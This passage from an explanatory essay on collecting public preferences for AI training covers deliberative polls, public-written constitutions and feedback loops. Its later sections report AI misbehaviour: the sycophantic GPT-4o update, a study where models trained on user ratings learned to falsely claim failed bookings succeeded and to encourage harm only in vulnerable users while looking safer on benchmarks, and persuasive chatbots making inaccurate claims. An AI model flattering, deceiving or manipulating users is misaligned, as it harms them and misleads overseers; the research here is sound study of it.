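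People can also gain by misreporting their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out for the Borda count. In the first column of the earlier table, B narrowly beats A. If the morning annotators pretended to prefer C to B, B's share would fall from 70% to 40% and A would come first with 60%. A rule that moves slowly doesn't prevent this, because the annotators can keep misreporting for as long as necessary.

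### Delay and the status quo

Slow rules favour whatever is already in place. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that, between two options, simple majority is the only rule that always gives a result (possibly a tie), treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets any single change of vote break a tie. A rule that requires 60% support for change doesn't treat the options alike. Under that rule, a policy with 55% support would stay if it were already in place but couldn't be newly adopted. Whoever chooses the starting policy therefore has lasting influence.

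Supporters of slow rules can answer that switching has its own drawbacks, and that people can plan only if decisions last. This is a good reason for some delay, but a weak one in emergencies such as the bank failure.

Community Notes shows how harmful waiting can be, because readers see a misleading post on its own until a note appears. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that notes appeared an average of 65.7 hours after the post. ISD, a research organisation that studies online disinformation, found a median of more than 15 hours, while most views of a post come in the first few hours. The average is much higher than the median partly because some notes appear very late and partly because the studies covered different posts. During two hurricanes in 2024, only 10% of the widely shared false claims that ISD sampled received a visible note, after an average of 46 hours.

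A platform can avoid some of this bias by making fast decisions expire. After the bank failure, it could switch to the cautious answer as soon as one hour's poll shows strong support, but return to the old answer after 48 hours unless a majority still prefers the new one. Depositors would get the warning when they need it, and a brief alarm would have no lasting effect. The final vote should use a simple majority of a fresh random sample, so that neither answer has an advantage for coming first.

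## Opinion after deliberation as the target

Voting rules and weighting schemes use the opinions people hold when asked. Deliberative polling, a method associated with the political scientist James Fishkin, measures what people think after they have spent hours or days learning about a question and discussing it. In its best-known trial, Americans' policy views changed a great deal over one weekend but had largely changed back ten months later. Fishkin and his co-authors think this doesn't undermine the method's main purpose. How long an opinion lasts matters more to AI companies, which have begun to consult the public about how their models should behave and may use the answers for months.

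### How a deliberative poll works

Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe the procedure:

1. Organisers draw a random sample of the population, taking people from different groups so that each has its proper share.
2. The participants answer a questionnaire before they see any information.
3. They receive briefing materials with arguments for and against each proposal. Advisers who disagree with one another have checked these for balance and accuracy.
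4. Organisers assign participants at random to small groups, which discuss the proposals with a moderator.
5. Each group agrees on questions to put to panels of experts with opposing views.
6. Participants answer the original questionnaire again, in confidence.

Where possible, a control group answers both questionnaires without the briefing or the discussions. Unlike citizens' juries, the small groups don't vote or try to reach agreement, so nobody has to go along with the others. Discussion seems to be essential. When earlier deliberative polls separated information from discussion, people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all.

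Fishkin and colleagues believe the second questionnaire shows what the public would think if it had the time and opportunity to consider an issue properly. No election or later poll can confirm this, because the wider public never goes through the process. The result therefore depends on the quality of the sample, the briefing and the discussions.

### America in One Room

In September 2019, 523 registered voters completed America in One Room, a long weekend of discussion in Dallas. They rated 47 proposals on the economy, immigration, the environment, health care and foreign policy from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). A control group of 844 answered much the same questions without attending.

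Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 of these proposals as extremely polarised. On each, at least 15% of Democrats chose one end of the scale, at least 15% of Republicans chose the other, and most people with an opinion in each party leaned towards the end their party's extreme group had chosen. After the weekend, the two parties' average ratings had moved significantly closer on 20 of the 26. Some changes reached 40 percentage points, among Republicans on the strictest immigration proposals and among Democrats on the most ambitious plans for redistribution.

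In PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022), for example, Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 66% to 34%, and Democratic support for a $15 federal minimum wage fell from 83% to 59%. Participants' feelings towards the other party also improved, by 13 points among Democrats and 14 among Republicans, according to *America in One Room*, an account by NORC, which recruited both groups.

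Extreme ratings tend to become milder when people answer again, because some of them were extreme by chance. The researchers had picked the 26 proposals for their extreme ratings, so some depolarisation was likely even without discussion. But the control group would have shown it too, and its ratings hardly moved. The result may still not apply to other people, because everyone in Dallas had agreed to go, and people who will give up a weekend to discuss politics may be easier to persuade than most.

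### Ten months later

Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, surveyed both groups again in July 2020, in October 2020 and after that November's presidential election. They averaged each person's ratings of the 26 polarised proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). By July, participants' scores had moved much of the way back to where they started. A small difference from the first survey remained, but once the researchers allowed for changes in the control group, the weekend's effect on policy views appeared to "wash out".

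In October, Joe Biden led Donald Trump in voting intentions by 28.2 points among participants and by 3.8 points among the controls. Participants also followed the campaign more closely, were more likely to think their political opinions were worth listening to, and more often knew which party controlled each house of Congress. The researchers call this a civic awakening and think it explains the difference in voting intentions.

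The researchers' own analysis suggests that the shift in policy views over the weekend explains only a small part of the 24.4-point difference in Biden's lead. A difference that large is equivalent to about 12% of voters switching from Trump to Biden, since each switch changes the lead by two votes. The shift in policy views accounted for only about two points of extra support for Biden. Attention to the campaign, confidence and knowledge helped to explain whether people intended to vote at all, but had no significant effect on their intention to vote for Biden. The researchers found no sign that uneven dropout had caused the gap. The remaining explanations are an effect of the weekend that they didn't measure, or a difference between the groups that existed from the start.

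### Whether it matters that people changed back

Fishkin and colleagues reply that reversion doesn't undermine a consultation. Its purpose is to find out what the public thinks "when the issues are fresh" and people have heard the competing arguments, and policymakers can treat that judgement as a recommendation. Afterwards memories fade, and people return to their usual friends and news sources. The reply depends on three premises:

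- People changed their answers because they had weighed the arguments.
- They changed back because they forgot those arguments or heard one-sided ones, not because they had thought better of it.
- Somebody acts on the recommendation while it is still current.

*Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on whether people weigh the arguments. If everyone merely drifts towards the middle, the person who most favoured a proposal at the start will still favour it most at the end. If people reconsider, some supporters and sceptics switch sides, and the order changes. The researchers measured this with Kendall's rank correlation. For every pair of people, it adds 1 if the same person is more in favour before and after, and subtracts 1 if the order reverses. It then divides the total by the number of pairs, so a value of 1 means that nobody changed places.

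They applied it to two online deliberative polls run with Meta. The 2022 poll covered virtual worlds and had 6,342 participants in 32 countries. The 2023 poll covered generative AI and had 1,529 participants in four countries. The correlation was lower for participants than for controls on 97% of questions in 2022 and 93% in 2023, so deliberation reshuffled opinions.

Participants changed their rankings only slightly more than controls did, though. In 2022 the typical correlation was 0.25 for participants and 0.30 for controls, which means that about 38% and 35% of pairs changed order. Most of this change would have happened without deliberation, as one would expect from how often people contradict themselves when they answer the same questions twice. Careless answers to the second questionnaire would also lower the correlation. A third questionnaire could separate the effect of carelessness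 from that of deliberation. If deliberation produces more settled opinions, participants should keep their order better than controls do between the second and third questionnaires.

Goyal and colleagues also studied what people said in a 2021 event with 617 participants at American colleges and universities. They used language models to rate 6,232 statements on how much they supported the proposal (from 0 for opposed to 2 for supportive), how well the speakers backed them up with examples, and how new their ideas were. When one room's statements were half a point more supportive than another's, its average opinion typically rose by 0.8 points more on the ten-point scale. This link was stronger where speakers gave examples, but new ideas made no detectable difference.

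The role of examples suggests that people respond to reasons. But the link also held, at about three quarters of its full strength, for people who hadn't spoken about the proposal. The discussion may have persuaded them, or they may have assumed that the majority in the room was right. A confidential questionnaire removes the need to please the group, but it can't stop people from taking the group's opinion as evidence. The study also wasn't an experiment, so people may have changed their minds while reading the briefing and then spoken in line with their new views.

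Averaging across many rooms limits the harm from group pressure. If the mix of people in a room typically pushes its average opinion up or down by 0.8 points, the average of 40 rooms will be off by only about 0.13 points. A single citizens' jury lacks this protection, and adding rooms doesn't help if the same slanted briefing pushes them all in one direction.

It's harder to establish why people changed back. Fishkin and colleagues mention news events among the causes, and the COVID-19 pandemic began during the ten months after the Dallas weekend. Someone who changed their view of health policy because of the pandemic had learned something, so their later answer might be the better guide. But the control group's policy views barely moved over the same months, so news alone probably doesn't explain why participants changed back. Forgetting and partisan pressure are better explanations, but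 participants may also have decided, once away from Dallas, that they had conceded too much.

Organisers could test whether forgetting explains the change by giving half of the returning participants the original briefing again before the follow-up survey. If they went back to the opinions they held at the end of the weekend, forgetting would be the likely cause. If they still held the views they had before the weekend, it would be hard to call the weekend's opinions their considered ones.

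Whether anyone acts on a recommendation in time depends on who asked for it. A legislature that votes a month after a deliberative poll can use the result as Fishkin and colleagues intend, but a company that trains a model on the result and uses the model for a year can't assume that the recommendation still holds after major news. One remedy is to ask participants for rules that cover possible future events. For example, before any bank has failed, they could decide what a chatbot should tell depositors if one does. The news would then change which part of the recommendation applies, and the company wouldn't need to consult anyone again during a crisis.

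### Shorter follow-ups

The effects of deliberation lasted better in a later event on electoral reform, where organisers waited only three months. More than 500 people took part online in 2023, and Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* follow-up study gives these results:

| Position | Before | After | Three months later | Share of the change left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore voting rights on release from prison | 50% | 65% | 58% | 53% |
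| Ranked-choice voting in congressional primaries | 44% | 53% | 49% | 56% |
| Against letting parties challenge voters and counts | 49% | 72% | 59% | 43% |
| Audit a random sample of ballots | 57% | 64% | 64% | 100% |
| Non-partisan chief electoral officers | 49% | 54% | 54% | 100% |

The three largest changes had shrunk by about half, while the two small ones had lasted in full. The average change probably lasted less well, because the lab reports only proposals on which participants still differed significantly from the control group.

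These results don't conflict with those from 2019. If half of an effect disappears every three months, only about 10% is left after ten months. A 15-point change would have shrunk to 1.5 points, too small to detect reliably with about 500 people. The subject may also have mattered, since participants in 2019 went home to a presidential campaign about the issues they had discussed. To separate the effects of timing and subject, organisers would have to question the same participants several times.

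Even so, half of the change lasted three months, which is far more than most political advertisements achieve. Even more of the gain in people's confidence lasted. The share who thought their political opinions were worth listening to rose from 65% to 75% over the electoral-reform event and was 74% three months later.

In *The Long-Term Effects of Deliberation Among First-Time Voters*, Siu followed more than 400 young Americans who deliberated in July 2024, surveying them before and after that year's election. She reports some lasting changes, including more support for bipartisan approaches to energy, but does not give the size of these changes in her summary. The Hoover Institution describes a similar event in July 2026 with 400 first-time voters.

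### Agreeing on what the question is about

Deliberation may also make people's preferences easier to combine. The three annotators ranked the savings answers A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, so majorities preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black showed that such a cycle can't happen if preferences are single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be placed along a line so that each person likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite on either side.

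The three answers could form a line based on how much the user has to do, from A (do nothing) to B (split your money) to C (see an adviser). On this line, someone whose favourite is C should prefer B to A. The ranking C, A, B doesn't fit because it puts the middle option last. No line fits all three annotators, because whichever option is in the middle is some annotator's last choice.

Suppose 34 people rank the answers A, B, C, another 33 rank them B, C, A, and another 33 rank them C, A, B. The majorities form a cycle, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. After the whole group discusses the question, 18 of the last 33 come to see the answers as points on a scale of how much the user should do. They still like C best but now prefer B to A. B then beats A by 51 to 49 and C by 67 to 33, so the cycle is gone, although nobody's favourite has changed and the other 15 people's rankings still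 don't fit that scale. A reward model trained on everyone's comparisons would go from scoring the three answers nearly equally to scoring B clearly highest.

In 2013, Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean tested this idea on data from deliberative polls. They looked for the line that fitted the most participants and found that it fitted a larger share after deliberation. The increase was greater on less prominent issues and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. Substantive agreement didn't generally increase. Similarly, in Meta's 2022 forum, participants disagreed more on 28 of the 71 questions after deliberating, while the controls disagreed more on only two.

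One known way around Arrow's theorem is to assume that some combinations of rankings never occur, and this evidence suggests that deliberation makes that assumption more accurate. The assumption works less well for questions with several independent parts. If people care separately about how cautious a chatbot is and how friendly it sounds, one line can't represent both preferences. The 2013 comparison also covers only preferences just before and just after deliberation, so the cycles might return as people go back to their earlier views.

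### Public input on AI models

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a constitution, a written list of principles. In this method, called Constitutional AI, a model follows instructions such as "choose the response that is most respectful" to compare answers, and its comparisons replace human ones in training. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which members of the public wrote the principles.

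A sample of 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. Participants had to be somewhat familiar with generative AI. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant or offensive statements, which left 275.

To choose among these, the researchers sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted, then multiplied the two groups' levels of support for each statement. A statement scores 0.59 if 98% of one group and 60% of the other support it, but 0.74 if 86% of both do. They kept the highest-scoring statements until they had as many separate ideas as Anthropic's own constitution, which put the cut-off at 0.723.

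Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's principles and an otherwise identical one on Anthropic's. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability, and the two models did about equally well at mathematics, language understanding and helpfulness. The researchers had no direct measure of whether either model followed its principles.

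*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule. The scoring formula partly addresses this, because a statement needed at least 72% support in both groups to pass. But the formula protects a minority only if it is large and distinctive enough to form its own group. Disabled people, for example, could be spread across both groups and be outvoted in each.

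Each participant voted in a single round, so we can't tell from the data how many would have voted the same way a week later. Even if nobody's opinion had changed, a second sample of votes could have led to a different selection of statements. The 275 statements received an average of about 139 votes each, roughly 90 from one group and 50 from the other. If true support in both groups is 85%, the true score is 0.72, but the measured score could easily fall between 0.62 and 0.83 by chance. The median score was 0.70, so many statements were probably close enough to the cut-off for a second sample to reverse the decision.

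OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of up to 20 prompts and explained their choices. Most of the prompts were on subjects where reasonable people differ. A language model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec, adopted some and rejected or postponed others.

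The company acknowledges that it didn't ask participants afterward whether the proposals matched what they had meant. It also says that its method doesn't capture how principles shift over time and that people need more time to deliberate.

In a later OpenAI study, *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) turned participants' reasons into lists of criteria for a good answer to each prompt, then tested whether these criteria predicted people's choices. Of the original participants, 685 returned, and 297 new people joined them. In both groups, people chose the answer that scored higher on the criteria in a little over 60% of comparisons.

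The returning participants saw prompts they had judged before but ranked new answers, so the study doesn't show how often they would have repeated an earlier choice. This makes the 60% hard to interpret. In the small study of chatbots that use stored personal information, people repeated only 68% of their preferences after three days. If OpenAI's participants were equally inconsistent, a prediction rate of 60% would be quite good. Repeating one old pair of answers per prompt would have measured their consistency with little extra work. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says that it is still investing in collective alignment, so it may be able to add this check to a later study.

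Deliberative polls ask the same people the same questions before and after discussion. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* lists six participating companies, including Microsoft and Meta. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical and financial ones, but became more open to these if the agent had to get approval before completing an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent.

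A rule such as "ask before you pay" will probably stay useful longer than a verdict on whether today's agents are safe, because it doesn't depend on how capable agents currently are. But a second questionnaire at the end of the event can't show whether participants still hold these views when they next use an agent. The lab planned another forum with more companies for 2026, and could include some of the 2025 participants.

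### Software as mediator and delegate

Language models can take over part of the deliberation. In 2024, Michael Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented a mediator called the Habermas Machine. Each member of a small group writes down an opinion, and the model drafts statements meant to win the whole group's support. The members rank and criticise the drafts, and the model revises them. In tests with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Groups also became less divided, judging by the positions members reported before and after the exchange.

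*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Prabhu, 2026) goes further and has AI agents deliberate on people's behalf. In a study with 746 participants, people preferred this to giving their input to a single AI model, though most would rather have taken part themselves. The agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness.

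Agents could deliberate on their owners' behalf every hour, which the owners couldn't do themselves. But an agent's conclusion isn't its owner's considered judgement, because the owner hasn't heard the arguments. Researchers could test how closely the two match by having the owner deliberate directly and comparing the results. Measuring owners' satisfaction wouldn't test this, since people may be happy with an agent that never reconsiders anything.

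Agents also had more influence when their owners told them to be wordier or less cooperative. Stanford's online platform for human deliberation reduces a similar problem by limiting each speaking turn to 45 seconds. A platform for agents would need some equivalent, or people who know how to write instructions would have more influence than others.

### Cost, framing and the people who weren't there

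Deliberation takes far more of people's time than ordinary annotation. In Dallas, participants discussed five topics, each in a 90-minute small-group session and a 90-minute expert session, for a total of about 15 hours. For 523 people, that is about 7,800 hours, or about 167 hours for each of the 47 proposals. Annotators who needed a minute per comparison could have made 10,000 comparisons in the time spent on one proposal. Online platforms with automated moderators reduce travel and staff costs, but participants still spend as much time deliberating.

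Because of the cost, samples are often small. In October 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll on regulating AI systems that make decisions about people. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado, whose AI law was the subject. With 52 people, an even split has a margin of error of about 14 points. Before-and-after comparisons are more precise because they involve the same people, but such a small group gives only a rough estimate of how many Coloradans would support the law.

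Organisers also influence the result by choosing the questions and the options. Huang and colleagues removed the statement that "the AI should report illegal activity" because a chatbot at the time had no means of doing so. AI agents can now send messages and file forms, so the question has become practical, but the voters of 2023 never got to answer it. If the answers on offer are all similar, people can't express what they disagree about, however long they deliberate. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a study of 15,000 people in five countries, found that people's preferences varied far more than the answers of 21 leading language models. OpenAI tried to avoid offering similar answers by generating them from deliberately different viewpoints.

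Companies that pay for a consultation have an interest in its outcome, even when outside experts check the briefing. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, therefore calls for a citizens' assembly that is independent of both AI companies and national governments. Framing would remain, because somebody still has to write the briefing. Organisers could measure the effect of framing by having two teams with opposing views each write a briefing, and giving each briefing to half the rooms. If the two halves reached different conclusions, the result would depend too much on who wrote the briefing to count as the public's judgement.

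The remaining difficulty is that nearly everyone else has missed the discussion. If 1,000 people out of a million deliberate and support for a proposal rises by 30 points among them, support in the whole population rises by 0.03 points. A chatbot that followed the participants' new view would seem to disagree with most of its users, who would not have heard the arguments for it. Its developer could publish those arguments, but the earlier deliberative polls suggest that few people change their minds after reading arguments without discussing them.

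## Systems that change the opinions they learn from

A chatbot can discuss a question with every one of its users, so it may change more minds than published arguments do. If its developer also learns from those users' opinions, the opinions it has changed will seem to confirm that it was right. In experiments, one conversation with a chatbot instructed to persuade moves political opinions by about 9 points on average, and more than half of the shift disappears within a month. Chatbots rarely get the chance to argue about politics in ordinary use. There is better evidence for a different danger, that training on users' approval teaches a chatbot to flatter them.

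### How the loop works

Suppose no bank has failed and 60% of a chatbot's users prefer to be told that their savings are safe, so the chatbot tells everybody that. After months of reading this answer, some of the other 40% come to agree, and the next survey shows 70% support. The chatbot caused the rise, but the developer may take it as proof that the chatbot was right.

Support for the reassuring answer can also rise without anyone changing their mind. If half of the dissatisfied 40% stop using the chatbot, 80 of every 100 users remain, and 60 of those 80, or 75%, prefer the reassuring answer. The system produced this increase by changing who uses it, which is called a composition effect.

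A small bias in measuring users' preferences can grow if the system also changes those preferences. Suppose the people who rate answers want 2 points more reassurance than users as a whole, and every point by which the chatbot moves also moves its users by 0.8 points before the next measurement. The first update moves the chatbot by 2 points and its users by 1.6. The next measurement includes both the users' shift and the original bias, so the chatbot moves to 3.6 points above its starting point. It keeps moving towards a limit of 2 / (1 − 0.8), or 10 points. By then users have moved by 8 points, so even a perfect survey of all users would show a gap of only 2 points between the chatbot and what they want. The influence is probably far below 0.8 for most subjects, but any influence above zero makes the total drift larger than the original bias, and at 1 or more the drift would have no limit.

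### When the reward itself can change

Researchers usually describe a system that acts over time as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of situations, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads to each possible next situation, and a fixed reward for every step. The system looks for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that earns the highest total reward.

Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can move the person from one state to another. The same action may therefore earn different rewards under different states' reward functions.

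In their main example, a system can either show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or do nothing. Showing them turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one, and doing nothing returns him to his usual self. His usual self values the conspiracy content at −100 and doing nothing at +10. As a conspiracy theorist, he values the content at +100 and doing nothing at −100. Over ten steps, starting with the usual Bob, the totals are:

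| Policy | As Bob feels at each moment | As the usual Bob judges it | As the conspiracy theorist judges it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never show the content | 100 | 100 | −1,000 |
| Always show the content | 800 | −1,000 | 1,000 |

A system that maximises satisfaction as Bob feels it at each moment will convert him. The first step scores −100 because the usual Bob still judges it, but every later step scores 100 because the new Bob does. Over n steps, always showing the content scores 100n − 200 and never showing it scores 10n, so conversion gives the higher total when n is at least 3. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that if a permanent change of preferences leads to a higher average reward than any policy that leaves the person alone, a system that plans far enough ahead will bring it about.

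Freezing Bob's initial preferences would protect him if the developer had measured them while he was his usual self. But if the developer had measured them while he was a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep showing him conspiracy content. If he then lost interest, it would try to draw him back, because his recorded preferences would still favour that content. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Measuring his preferences again at intervals may not fix this, since Bob will ask for more if he is still a conspiracy theorist. The same could happen to a whole public. If a developer fitted a reward model during a bank panic and then froze it, the system would keep giving cautious answers. If those answers kept depositors anxious, the next round of ratings would favour caution too.

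A system that serves a person's frozen preferences can even push that person away from the state that produced them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek longs to be a poet, though he would dislike the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition encourages him to become a poet and then keeps him at it even though he is miserable.

Carroll and colleagues give a second example with exactly the same rewards as Bob's. A fitness app can nudge a tired woman, Diana, off the couch. She hates the nudge while she is tired but is glad of it once she is energised. Someone might well think that the usual Bob and the energised Diana should decide, but no formula that uses only the rewards can give both answers. Whether a changed preference has authority is a moral question that the mathematics does not settle.

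### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to define what the system should maximise, and find a fault in each:

| Notion | Whose preferences count | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Favours turning people into someone easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores all earlier objections, so it favours converting Bob even in a single step |
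| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Locks preferences in, and can make people miserable later, like Derek |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had at each moment without the system | Gives up on helping people to improve their preferences, and still makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, provided the system leaves the course of their preferences unchanged | Often permits nothing except inaction |
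| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Allows influence that pays off at once, and weakens systems that need to plan |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose the set, and the system may still push people away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have, none of which may fare worse than with no system | A single objecting self can block everything, so Bob's system may only do nothing |

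Recommender systems that learn from clicks come close to using real-time reward. RLHF resembles final reward, because annotators judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have swayed them. RLHF also resembles myopic reward when developers train on single answers.

All eight notions either allow unwanted influence or make the system too risk-averse to be useful. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously hopeful because people help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. They also suggest extending the model from one person to the combined preferences of a society.

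Their paper is theoretical, and later work has looked for the loop in simulations and in records of real conversations. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a population that settles on confident false beliefs because people trust a language model too much and the model learns from them. In its simulations, the variety of beliefs shrinks well before the population is locked in, so developers could monitor variety as an early warning. The study also found that the concepts in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, became less varied when new model versions came out. This supports the hypothesis only partly, as the study acknowledges. A new version may also attract different users with different questions. The work also doesn't settle which of the eight notions developers should adopt.

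### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

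ChatGPT's training combined several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

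A small change in weights can have a sudden effect of this kind. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer at 10 and a flattering one at 7, while the thumbs signal scores them at 5 and 9. If the thumbs signal has a weight of 30%, the honest answer wins by 8.5 to 7.6. At 50%, the flattering answer wins by 8 to 7.5. The order reverses at a weight of about 43%, which developers might never reach if they tested each change separately.

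OpenAI's automated tests of the new model generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. It also tried the model on a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the model anyway because of the users' response.

That trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the company had just trained the model to improve. If users' approval had taught the model to flatter, the same approval would give it good ratings in the trial. OpenAI reached the same view more cautiously, saying that the tests lacked the right signals.

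The release finished on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then promised several changes:

- It would treat problems of behaviour, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release, even if users in a trial liked the model.
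- It would add tests for sycophancy to its release process.
- It would give more weight to testers' impressions, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before its release.
- It would announce small updates as well as large ones, with their known limitations.

The incident shows only half of the loop. Users' approval misled OpenAI about its own model, but the company reported no evidence that the model had changed what users wanted, and a few days would have been a short time for that to happen. The new sycophancy tests should catch the same fault if it recurs, but the promise to listen to uneasy testers probably matters more for catching unforeseen faults.

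### Training directly on users' approval

The other half of the loop appeared in a simulation published five months earlier. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small open language model, Llama 3, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, whom other language models played. The starting model had already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all cases. They used four settings:

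- **Therapy.** Users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved of answers that supported them. The model learned to encourage them.
- **Bookings.** The booking tool failed, but users couldn't see this. The model learned to say that it had made the booking.
- **Advice.** Users were unsure whether to try something harmful. Those who tried it had a good experience at first and then rated the chatbot more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more users went ahead.
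- **Politics.** Users asked about controversial subjects in a way that revealed their views. The model learned to agree strongly, however extreme the view.

The advice setting is closest to Bob's, because the model got approval by changing what the user did and felt. It learned to do this in only a few rounds of training, on conversations one or two exchanges long.

Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only some users reward harmful encouragement. Even when just 2% of users did so, the model learned to recognise these vulnerable users from their descriptions and gave harmful encouragement only to them, while giving everyone else proper advice. An auditor who tried the model with 100 randomly chosen users would meet about two vulnerable ones on average, and none 13% of the time.

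Two obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding standard safety examples barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. But it improved the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which made the model look safer than it was. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking setting, however, the trained model stopped lying about the booking and began talking users out of their trips, which is harder to detect.

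The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the results show how training on such feedback affects a model, but not how many real people give it. They think paid annotators are safer in one respect, because the model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge it and so can't adapt to that person's weaknesses.

Evidence from real users shows a similar but milder effect. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model for the Meta AI chatbot partly on the "Love" reactions that users gave its answers. They fitted a reward model to a million examples and added its predictions to rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a trial with live users, giving these predictions a small weight raised the number of Love reactions by 9.7%, and tripling that weight raised it by 28%.

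Since only about 0.1% of answers get a heart, a 28% rise means about three more hearts per 10,000 answers. At the same time, the model's helpfulness and safety scores fell and its tone became more bubbly. When the researchers optimized too strongly for hearts, the model kept adding "Bye! Sending Love!" to its answers. People often use hearts to end a conversation warmly, which would explain why a farewell got more of them.

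Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the heart predictor's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users, so a developer can predict approval well. Han and colleagues recommend the predictor as a check before releases, alongside tests of helpfulness, accuracy and safety. However, a sycophantic model would also pass the predictor's check. People who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later, but continued use is a poor measure of benefit, as the model of impulsive and reflective selves showed for social media.

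### How far chatbots shift political opinion

A chatbot instructed to persuade can change political opinions substantially. In the largest experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinions by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would move opinions by 15.9 points.

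Chatbots persuaded mainly by offering many factual claims, and those claims were less accurate in the most persuasive conditions. About 30% of claims were inaccurate in the conditions built for maximum persuasion, compared with 16% on average. The researchers also trained a reward model to predict how much each reply would shift the user's opinion, and used it to choose the best of at least 12 possible replies. Choosing replies this way added 2.3 points to the effect of two open models. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point.

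*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that newer chatbots were more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers. The chatbots lost their advantage over the debaters when the researchers limited them to human writing speed and message length. This suggests that the advantage came from how much information they could supply.

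Much of the effect fades, but some of it can last for months:

| Study | What changed opinion | Time until the follow-up | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | One political conversation | One month | 36–42% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | One political conversation | Five to ten months, typically ten | 14% |

In the second study, the effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the effect had kept shrinking by 60% a month, almost none of it would have remained by then. Opinions therefore seem to return quickly at first and then more slowly, as they do after advertisements, though the two studies used different models and issues. Effects on feelings may fade sooner. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats felt warmer towards Republicans after a five-minute conversation with a chatbot about how Republicans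 think, but most of that change was gone a week later.

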